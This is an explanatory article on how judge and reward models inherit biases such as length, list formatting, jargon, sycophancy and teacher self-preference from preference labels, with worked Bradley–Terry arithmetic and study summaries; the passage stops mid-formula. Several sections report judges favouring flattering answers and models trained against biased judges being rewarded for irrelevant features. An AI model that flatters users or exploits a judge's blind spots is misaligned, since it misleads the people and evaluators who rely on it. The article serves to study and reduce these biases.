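# Bias that judge models inherit from preference data, and how to reduce it when a judge moves to a new domain

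## How judge models are trained and what counts as bias

A judge model is a language model that scores the answers of other language models or picks the better of two. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model (the base model) further on records of which of two answers a human or AI annotator preferred. These records reflect quality, but they also contain other patterns. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, a judge can learn to favour length itself, and may continue to do so on material where length has nothing to do with merit. An inherited bias is a systematic skew in the judge's verdicts that comes from such a pattern in its training labels.

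*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap that judge models fill. Expert readers give the most thorough assessments, but they are expensive and slow. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of a story's quality. A judge model is meant to assess text at the scale of a metric, with judgment close to an expert's.

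Judges have two main uses. Researchers use them to rank models by counting how often the judge prefers one model's answers to another's, and a biased judge distorts that ranking. Developers also use them to train other models, shifting each model toward attempts that the judge scores highly. A biased judge then rewards the model for producing the irrelevant feature the judge favors (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*).

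### Why people train small judges

Many developers skip the fine-tuning and prompt a large general-purpose model to judge. The reasons to use a small dedicated judge instead are cost and control. Reinforcement learning calls the judge constantly. *DecomposeRL* (2026), by Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, describes a claim-checking system in which each training attempt triggers several judge calls per question. Because of the expense, they cut their training set to about 5,000 claims. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, also cites privacy, latency and vendors changing models without notice.

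*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from PayPal, where a judge sorts transcripts of AI coding sessions before they enter a training corpus. This judge answers fixed questions about each session instead of comparing answers, but the economics are the same. A frontier model cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions. The small in-house judge costs about six cents, and the source code in the transcripts never leaves the company. Being able to fix the judge's version mattered as much as price. When two frontier judges labeled sessions again and agreed on a category, their label matched the one already on file only 26.9% of the time, because the models, prompts and categories had all changed since. The company gives up some accuracy by using the small judge, which reproduces the frontier judge's label 83 to 85% of the time on whether a session is coding work, and just under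 70% of the time when choosing among eight subject areas.

### One preference pair, two kinds of judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. The user asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer is that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, but that political positions can change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the "chosen" answer and the other is the "rejected" one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make up a preference pair.

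A **reward model**, also called a discriminative judge, gives each answer a single number. To make one, a developer removes the base model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and attaches a small layer that outputs a score. The developer then runs the model once on the prompt with answer A and once on the prompt with answer B, which yields two scores, r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns these into a probability:

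P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the untrained model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. Training lowers the loss, −ln P, where P is that probability. Here the loss is 0.37. If a later version widens the difference to 2.0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the original scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the correction would have been more than twice as strong as in the first case. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

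This procedure does not define quality. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features that the base model extracts from the text. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences in these features between chosen and rejected answers. The Ramaphosa answer names a different president from its rival, but it is also much longer, hedges, and offers advice. A single pair is not enough to determine which of these differences explains the preference. Other pairs can separate their effects if they include long answers that lost and blunt answers that won. If the collection has few such pairs, the explanation remains uncertain.

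A **generative judge** reads a prompt containing a question and two answers, labeled A and B, and writes a comparison that ends in a verdict. One way to train it is to have it imitate a teacher model, a stronger AI model whose verdicts and written feedback serve as examples. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write comparisons for 200,000 pairs of answers under 1,000 grading criteria, then fine-tuned smaller open models to reproduce both the comparisons and the verdicts.

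Judges are now more usually trained by reinforcement learning on the label alone, a method that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises. The judge writes several comparisons of the same pair. Each comparison scores 1 if its verdict matches the annotator's label and 0 if not, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts correctly pick the Ramaphosa answer, the average is 0.75, each correct attempt gets about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Every word of an attempt, including the reasons it gives, receives the same credit, whether or not those reasons are good.

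With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues used another language model to compare the judges' reasons with critiques that human annotators had written for the same pairs. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached correct verdicts with flawed reasons 26% of the time, and one 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned judge did so 44% of the time. These percentages are rough because they depend on the model's comparisons, which the team checked on only 49 examples. In one case, a judge calls two answers about the causes of the French Revolution factually correct and picks the first for its better structure. The human critic also picks the first, but because the second contains historical inaccuracies. Training on the label alone would fully reward that judge for deciding by structure.

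Generating written reasons also takes a lot of compute. A reward model does about as much work as generating one word-piece, while a generative judge may write hundreds. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at more than a hundredfold for models of similar size. In the paper's tests, the best generative judge was one or two percentage points more accurate. Reward models therefore remain the practical choice inside reinforcement learning, which requires a huge number of calls.

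### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from paid annotators. The HelpSteer3-Preference collection, which Nvidia released in 2025, has 40,476 pairs of responses labeled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and code questions, and a second firm, Translated, supplied those for other languages. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart.

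Preferences can be inferred more cheaply from users' votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but scored higher. Reddit users were not asked which comment was better, and they may upvote a joke as readily as good advice.

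The third source is a teacher model. For UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then did all the labelling, without human annotators. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale.

Many collections mix these sources, which makes it easy to lose track of who labelled what. The most widely reused of these is the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). They report that humans labelled 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled the remaining 73%. A pattern in the Skywork labels may therefore have little to do with human preferences.

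Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe its much larger successor in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators verified a small "gold" portion, language models labelled a "silver" portion using the gold examples as a guide, and reward models filtered the rest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still draws its training pairs mainly from two older datasets, the 80,000-pair Skywork collection and UltraFeedback. The Skywork team also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or very similar training data. Any bias in those shared models or data is therefore likely to appear in many judges.

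### Bias and error

The definition of bias used here comes from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark JudgeBiasBench. Let Q be how well an answer does the task, Z the answer's task-irrelevant attributes, such as tone or formatting, and C the context of the judgment, such as the order of the two answers. An ideal judge's verdict depends only on Q. A judge has a judgment bias if its verdicts change systematically when Z or C changes and Q stays fixed, so a wrong verdict is not necessarily a biased one.

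A judgment error is a failure to estimate Q itself. For example, when the question is the square root of 36, one answer says 6 and another says 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". The two answers are similar in length and style. A judge that picks 7 has missed the arithmetic error, and we can explain its mistake without any irrelevant attribute.

Now take the question whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer says that 0.9 is. The other says that after detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater. A judge that picks the second might be responding to the padding, or it might be unable to compare decimals. The verdict alone cannot settle which. Strip out the padding and ask again: if the judge switches to the right answer, the padding was doing the work, and if it still picks 0.11, the trouble is ignorance. (One switch could be chance, so a real test needs many such pairs.)

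Researchers have not always separated bias from error. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice faulty reasoning, among its twelve biases, while Zhou and colleagues reclassify it as error. The distinction affects the remedy, since balancing answer lengths in the training data will not teach a judge to compare decimals. In practice, bias and error probably reinforce each other. A judge that cannot work out which answer is right has little to go on except surface features.

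Four biases come up repeatedly:

- **Length bias** is a preference for the longer answer when the extra words add nothing.
- **Position bias** is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt. It cannot arise in a reward model that scores each answer separately.
- **Sycophancy bias** is a preference for answers that agree with or flatter the user, whether or not the user is right.
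- **Identity bias** is a change of verdict in response to a cue about gender, race or another social group, such as an answer that opens with "I am a woman".

### Counterfactual pairs

Under this definition, testing for bias requires Q to stay fixed while Z varies, which rarely happens in ordinary data. Long answers are often also more complete, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence of bias. Researchers therefore construct counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, one version states in a sentence that exercise improves heart health, bones and mood, and the other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list.

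To make each pair, a language model rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The pair consists of these two rewrites because, if the original were compared with a rewrite, the judge might respond to other traces that the rewriting model leaves in the text.

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the judge disagrees with the majority of human raters. People may have good reason to prefer a version with a list, so the ideal skew rate is not necessarily 50%. A judge can also match the human skew rate and still disagree with people on individual pairs. If a judge prefers the version with a list in 80 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 70, the two may disagree on as few as 10 pairs or as many as 50.

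The weak point is the phrase "as far as possible". In the team's example about length, the short answer says that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. Some readers would consider that better advice, so a judge that prefers it is not obviously biased.

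### Source and target domains

A judge's source domain is the kind of material it was trained on, and its target domain is the kind it is later used on. The two can differ in subject, language, or the generation of models that wrote the answers. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, come from models that were popular in August 2024. Early evaluations mostly did not test judges outside their source domain. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that the first fine-tuned judges, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their own test sets, but that their developers had mostly built those test sets the same way as the training data.

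A change of domain can also change what counts as quality. For the code questions in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia told annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed good style, as well as whether it worked. They then trained a reward model on those pairs alone and tested it on two benchmarks where only correctness counts. Comments in the code were therefore part of Q for the annotators but part of Z on the benchmarks. The model scored 65.5% on the code section of one benchmark and 54.8% on the other, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained only on the science questions did better on both, at 68.5% and 66.7%. The team hypothesizes that the mismatch of standards explains these results.

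## How a regularity in human labels becomes a preference of the judge

A judge that picks the list whenever two answers differ only in layout could have acquired that habit from its labels in three ways.

The judge may prefer lists because the annotators did. Someone who compares dozens of answers in a sitting may find a list easier to check and choose it over a paragraph with the same content. Whether this preference is a bias depends on the task, since layout affects the quality of a recipe but not the validity of a proof.

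Or the annotators may not care about layout at all, but the lists they read happened to be the more complete answers. The judge can then learn to treat a list as a proxy for quality. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on judges that reason before they score, reports an extreme case in the Skywork collection. In one of the collection's sources, the rejected answers consistently contain a stray formatting marker, and the chosen answers do not. That source supplies about 30% of the collection, mostly mathematics and code. Nobody cares about such markers, but a judge could get every one of those pairs right by looking for this one. The *RM-R1* team dropped all of these pairs before training.

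In amplification, the annotators have a slight preference for a feature, for whatever reason, and the judge learns a much stronger one. This can occur alongside a shared taste or a proxy.

Telling annotators to ignore layout would help if the judge's bias came from their own taste in layout. It would not help if the judge had learned to use layout as a proxy for another quality the annotators preferred, because they were already ignoring layout.

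### What would prove inheritance

To show that a judge inherited a bias from its labels, a researcher needs three findings together:

- The regularity is in the data. Among pairs where only one answer has the feature, annotators chose that answer noticeably more or less than half the time.
- The judge favours (or avoids) the feature on counterfactual pairs.
- Changing the data changes the judge, while the base model and the training procedure stay the same.

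Without the first finding, the preference must have come from somewhere else. Without the second, the judge may be responding to completeness or correctness. The third is the hardest to get and matters most, because the base model may have favoured lists before it was trained on any labels, in which case the judge's preference would merely coincide with the regularity in the data. Showing amplification also requires comparing the judge with the people who supplied its labels.

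### From a 65.5% tilt to a fixed preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of the Skywork training pairs. Where one answer was a list and the other was not, the list was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model with a single feature shows what training does with such a number. Let the score be b for a list and 0 for anything else. On a pair with one list, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

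P(list chosen) = σ(b),

and the average loss over those pairs is

−0.655 ln σ(b) − 0.345 ln(1 − σ(b)).

The slope of this loss is σ(b) − 0.655. Training therefore stops moving b when σ(b) = 0.655, which gives

b = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64.

Pairs with two lists or none do not affect the result, since their scores are equal whatever b is.

The model gives the list a 65.5% chance of being preferred, which is exactly the annotators' rate. The exaggeration arises when the judge must pick a winner, because it always picks the higher score, and 0.64 is higher than 0. Out of 100 pairs that are equal in every other respect, annotators would choose the list about 65 times and the judge would choose it 100 times. In the same sample, annotators preferred jargon only 54.4% of the time, which gives a bonus of 0.18. The judge would still pick the jargon 100 times out of 100, because only the sign of the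 bonus matters when the answers are otherwise equal.

The size of the preference for lists matters when the answers also differ in other ways. If both answers are prose and one is better by 0.5 on the same scale, annotators choose the better one 62% of the time. If the other answer is reformatted as a list, annotators choose the prose answer 47% of the time. The judge never chooses it, because a prose answer has to be better by more than 0.64 to win.

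A generative judge trained by reinforcement learning, with a point for each verdict that matches the label, learns the same preference more directly. Annotators choose the list in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs. A judge that chose it at the same rate would match the label in about 55% of cases (0.655² + 0.345²). A judge that always chose it would match in 65.5%, so training favors always choosing the list.

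This arithmetic makes skew rates hard to interpret. Real counterfactual pairs are never perfectly matched, because rewriting also changes the score in small ways unrelated to the feature. If those changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge with a list bonus of 0.64 picks the list in 90% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 1, it picks the list in 74%. So a judge that learned its annotators' taste exactly can still have a skew rate far above 65.5%. Majority votes also exaggerate human preferences, though less. If each of three raters independently picks the list with probability 0.655, the majority picks it 72.5% of the time.

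### When quality is in the model too

The one-feature model's bonus for lists includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany lists. Suppose 2,000 pairs contain one list each, and the list is the better answer in 1,500 of them. The annotators ignore layout and choose the better answer 81% of the time. They then choose the list in 1,215 of the 1,500 pairs where it is better and in 95 of the 500 where it is worse, for a total of 1,310, or 65.5%. This is the same count as before, even though these annotators have no preference for lists. A model that also includes a perfect measure of quality gives the better answer a weight of 1.45 and the list a bonus of zero.

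No judge measures quality perfectly. If this judge identifies the better answer only 80% of the time, the best fit to the same labels gives the list a bonus of about 0.49. Layout now provides information about quality that the judge would otherwise miss, so using it improves the predictions. This improvement is larger for judges that are worse at the task.

Votes by real users show the same shrinkage. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. LMSYS, the group behind the site, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those votes in *Does style matter?* (2024), with one term for each model's overall strength and others for style. When the style terms covered lists, headers and bold text but not length, the list coefficient was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, and the coefficient for length was 0.249. (The units are normalised differences, so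 these figures are not comparable with 0.64.) Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for length, or for something that comes with length. LMSYS warns that length may itself be a proxy for quality, for example when the longer answer includes the reasoning.

A full-sized reward model has no single list bonus, because it can value a list differently in each context. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which a user holds a false belief and annotators choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects it. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's preferences and data are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement overall when this average is positive, and correction when it is negative.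 When all pairs have the same odds, the average is the log of those odds, as computed above for lists.

When the odds vary between pairs, a raw count can mislead. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Overall they choose agreement 54.1% of the time, so the one-feature model would give it a bonus of 0.16. But the average log-odds is −0.09, so the full model would on average score agreement slightly lower. A count as close to even as the 54.4% for jargon is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge will favor or penalize jargon.

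Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a reward model select the best of several answers from another model. With more candidates, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the rest. This increase happens after the judge has learned its preference, so it is separate from amplification inside the judge. They also conjecture that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt does the labelling, because that person may believe the mistake.

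### People and judges on the same pairs

The Bharadwaj study compares judges with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, the team had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and rewrite the answers into counterfactual pairs. The questions for length, lists and jargon were ordinary one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The questions for sycophancy contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Those for vagueness mostly ask about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

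For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote became the human verdict. Paid online raters in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four features. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about, voted on those pairs. The judge models were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, and three general models prompted to pick a winner: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

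Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the features differed widely. On lists, they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models picked the list version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. This looks like a shared preference, and a judge that picked fewer lists would match these raters less closely.

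People chose the version with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The two disagreed on more than half the pairs, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices at least as well. The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon and didn't share the raters' dislike of it. They also disagreed with people on more than half the pairs testing vagueness, but there they favoured the vague version, choosing it about 61% of the time. They favoured length too, choosing the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

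People picked the flattering answer in about half of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and the prompted judges in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. The reward models still disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the gaps on jargon and length are reliable but small differences are not.

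The paper also reports correlations between how much more of a feature one answer has and whether it wins. On the rewritten pairs, the average over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Part of this gap could be noise, because votes vary from one rater to the next, which pulls people's correlation towards zero, while a reward model gives the same verdict every time. But noise does not turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so on average the reward models favour these features and the raters disfavour them.

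On jargon, the study found a disagreement between two sets of labels, and the judge is closer to the set it learned from. The training labels slightly favour jargon, at 54.4%, while the new raters behind the −0.12, a different group of people, clearly dislike it. A reward model that picks jargon 47.5% of the time is much closer to its training labels than to the new raters. The jargon result therefore doesn't support the study's suggestion that models magnify subtle patterns in their training data.

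### Whose preference the labels record

Most of the Skywork labels came from the reward model ArmoRM, although the paper calls them human preferences. According to Liu and colleagues, who assembled the collection, a Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt in the part ArmoRM labeled, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. About half of these pairs are answers to mathematics problems.

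A direct test suggests that the 65.5% does not reflect a preference in ArmoRM for list formatting itself. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took 200 answers with lists, removed the list formatting, and had several judges compare the versions. ArmoRM picked the list version 50.5% of the time, which is no preference. When the same team removed bold text instead, ArmoRM picked the bold version 98% of the time. The lists in Skywork may therefore have won because they tended to contain bold headings, or because a worked solution in numbered steps is more often right. Either would make the list a proxy in the labels, even though people and judges both prefer lists on the rewritten pairs. Nobody has separated these explanations on the Skywork pairs themselves.

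The link from the training data to the judges has other weak points. The researchers inspected 2,500 of about 77,000 examples and used GPT-4o to decide which answers counted as lists or jargon. Only pairs that differ in a feature bear on its count, so each percentage rests on fewer than 2,500 examples. All four reward models learned from the same collection, so there is no judge trained on different data to compare them with. If all four favour vague answers, the cause could be Skywork, something in the Gemma and Llama base models, or the way reward models generally learn. For lists, the diagnosis supplies the first two findings but leaves the third open. Fine-tuning the models on new pairs that penalise each feature reduced the skew, but this doesn't show that the old data caused it, because new data could also reduce a preference that came from somewhere else.

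### Judges and researchers on citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to citations, which matter more as people use AI for literature searches. It analyses 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between two model-written scientific answers with references. Its regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, including answer length and how much unique content each answer has, and allows for differences between subjects and between the models that wrote the answers.

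Researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider spread of sources but contained fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the spread raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. All four judge models that compared the same pairs rewarded the spread more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained as a judge, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, but Gemma and Qwen showed no reliable effect.

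The gap between 12.8 and 3.5 looks like amplification, but the study cannot establish that. Skywork-Critic dates from 2024 and SciArena from 2025, so the judge did not learn from these researchers' votes. The other three judges are general models. The regression only compares preferences, and the study stresses that its results are correlations. Human preferences also varied between datasets. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, longer answers had a large advantage (21.4 points per standard deviation), whereas length made no reliable difference to the SciArena researchers.

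Hou and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test on the smaller set, in which they damaged one answer's reference list without changing its text. Scrambling the words in the titles, or replacing the years with wrong ones, made all four judges less likely to pick that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But incorrect past years reduced an answer's chances more than future years did, whereas a reader checking the references would penalize future years more. The judges' choices therefore depend on the reference list, but not necessarily on whether it is valid. Unlike the human annotators, the judges had no access to the sources.

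### Changing the data

Researchers have met the third condition most directly for length, lists and elaborate style.

The oldest work is on length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions; Stack, which infers preferences from votes on technical forums; and RLCD, where a language model wrote a good answer and a deliberately unhelpful one. The longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively, a mild tilt toward length. Each reward model then scored eight answers to the same prompt, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. WebGPT had the smallest tilt in its labels but produced the strongest correlation, so the raw count is again a poor guide to what a judge will learn.

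Next they balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often at every size of length difference. The correlation disappeared for WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09). Since the base model and the method were the same, this is good evidence that the correlation in those two judges came from the labels. But the WebGPT judge's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original judge had mostly learned length, though the retrained one also had fewer pairs to learn from.

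On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. One possible reason is that a judge can reward something that grows with length, such as detail, without rewarding length itself. The correlation cannot separate these two effects because it was measured on natural answers rather than counterfactual pairs. The training records suggest another partial explanation. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their high-confidence verdicts, both right and wrong, mostly followed length. Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of easy pairs, where length predicts the preferred answer, can dominate training.

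The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality models, including the state of the art, and found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

For lists, Zhang and colleagues put the regularity in themselves. They started from pairs in UltraFeedback and deleted every one that contained a list. A reward model trained on the remainder had no preference, picking lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it, and trained again from the same base model:

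| Added list pairs, as a share of the data | Lists picked |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest dose is at most about 100 pairs. This experiment satisfies all three conditions and shows how little data a preference needs. It does not show that lists in ordinary data have as strong an effect. After the deletions, every pair in which only one answer had a list favored that answer, whereas in Skywork about a third of these pairs favor the answer without the list. With a tilt of 100%, the formula for the bonus has no finite answer, and training pushes the bonus up for as long as it runs.

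The closest thing to a test on Skywork itself is *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept the same pairs and base model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but changed how much each pair counts. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the judge's errors on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. They then retrained with new weights and swapped the labels on about 5% of the pairs.

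On the hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the original judge was right 42.4% of the time. After reweighting, it was right 56.6% of the time. Where style and correctness agreed, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, as expected if the judge had been using style as a shortcut. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers chose the weights with the help of the same benchmark, so the gain is probably overstated. The swapped labels also added some contrary evidence to the training signal that Skywork did not contain. Still, the judge's reliance on style dropped sharply without any new answers or a new base model.

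The new weights offer some evidence that, as with the Chatbot Arena votes, much of the apparent effect of lists was an effect of length. Pairs tended to lose weight when the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. They also tended to lose weight when the chosen answer had more numbered items, but that correlation almost disappeared among pairs of nearly equal length (it went from −0.075 to −0.006).

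Wang and colleagues reused the weights, without recalculating them, to train Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the bias fell in those models too. The weights worked partly on a Llama model. This transfer is what one would expect if the problem lies mainly in the pairs rather than in the quirks of one trained network. The improvement was very uneven across subjects. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on hard chat questions but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on hard code questions.

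## Bias learned from AI teachers

An AI model that supplies preference labels is often judging its own work. GPT-4 labelled several of the collections that developers use to train small judges, and many of the answers in them are GPT-4's. If the teacher favours its own answers, its labels record this, and a judge trained on them can learn to favour the teacher too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias. On pairs where the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model wrote the other, a judge has the bias if

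P(judge picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(the teacher's answer is better).

The sign ≫ means "is much greater than", but the definition doesn't say how much greater. A strong teacher's answers should win often, because they are often better. If GPT-4's answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, a judge should pick it about 70 times, and 85 would be too many.

These generative judges learn to reproduce the teacher's written feedback as well as its verdict, so bias can enter through either. The verdict is biased when the teacher picks its own answer over a better one. The feedback can be biased even when the verdict is right, if the reasons give weight to the wrong qualities. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback often praised informativeness, extensive citations and depth of reasoning, which are typical of GPT-4's own answers. In one of their examples, the trained judge rewards an answer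 for being vivid and knowledgeable and misses that it is off topic. The feedback can have a large effect on what the judge learns, because the training loss covers every word the judge has to reproduce and the verdict is only a word or so at the end of a paragraph of reasons.

### One base model, two teachers

To test this, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on two versions of the same questions and answers, one with labels and feedback from GPT-4 and the other with labels and feedback from GPT-3.5. They did this with both the AutoJ collection, which has about 3,400 pairs, and 2,000 pairs from the collection behind Prometheus 2.

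They then tested the judges on a filtered part of OffsetBias, a collection designed for training less biased judges. In each test pair, GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, following prompts that led it off topic or told it to include errors or leave things out. A different model wrote the better answer. Guessing would score 0.5, but Mistral-7B scored 0.322 before any training as a judge, which means it usually picked GPT-4's worse answer.

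| Training pairs | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AutoJ, all pairs | 0.269 | 0.182 |
| AutoJ, teachers' labels agree | 0.230 | 0.180 |
| Prometheus 2, all pairs | 0.314 | 0.253 |
| Prometheus 2, teachers' labels agree | 0.320 | 0.247 |

The judge with GPT-4 as its teacher did worse in every row. It did slightly better on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only those would have chosen the more biased judge. When trained on AutoJ, it agreed with people on 70.0% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with human-labelled answers, compared with 69.5% for the other judge.

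In the rows where the two teachers' labels agree, both judges have the same base model, inputs and labels, so apart from chance, only the teachers' written reasons can explain why one judge scores 0.180 and the other 0.230. The labels could still bias both judges, because both teachers may have wrongly preferred GPT-4's answer in the same pairs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the labels also contribute, since the gap between the judges on AutoJ shrinks from 0.087 to 0.050 once the labels are equal. That inference is weak, because the gap shrank as a result of the judge taught by GPT-3.5 getting worse, while the one taught by GPT-4 did not change. On the Prometheus 2 pairs, the gap grew slightly, from 0.061 to 0.073.

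### Teacher's answers or polished answers

Mistral-7B scored 0.322 on this test before any training on GPT-4's verdicts, which means it already picked GPT-4's bad answer about two times in three. The test may therefore measure a tendency to prefer fluent, detailed text even when it is wrong. Training on GPT-4's verdicts might strengthen that tendency without making a judge favour GPT-4 in particular.

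A comparison on MT-Bench partly answers this. It used pairs of answers in which one was from GPT-4 and the other from a different model. None of the answers was deliberately bad, and people had labelled the pairs. People preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time. The judge taught by GPT-4 on AutoJ picked it 75.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the judge taught by GPT-3.5 and 67.6% for one taught by a small Qwen model. A judge can exceed the human rate by applying people's taste more consistently than they do, as with lists. But that would raise the rate for all three judges, and the one taught by GPT-4 is 12.5 points above the human rate, while the other two are less than five points above it.

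So the bias also appears on natural answers. The comparison can't show whether the judge favours GPT-4's answers as such or any answer with that much detail. The difference hardly matters for ranking GPT-4 against other models, but it would matter for a judge that never sees GPT-4's answers.

There is a similar doubt about the teacher. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most evidence of models favouring their own answers comes from questions the judge finds hard. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to be unsure when it judges answers to that question, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Their control replaces the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and measures how much more often the judge picks its own:

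excess = P(picks own inferior answer) − P(picks another model's inferior answer).

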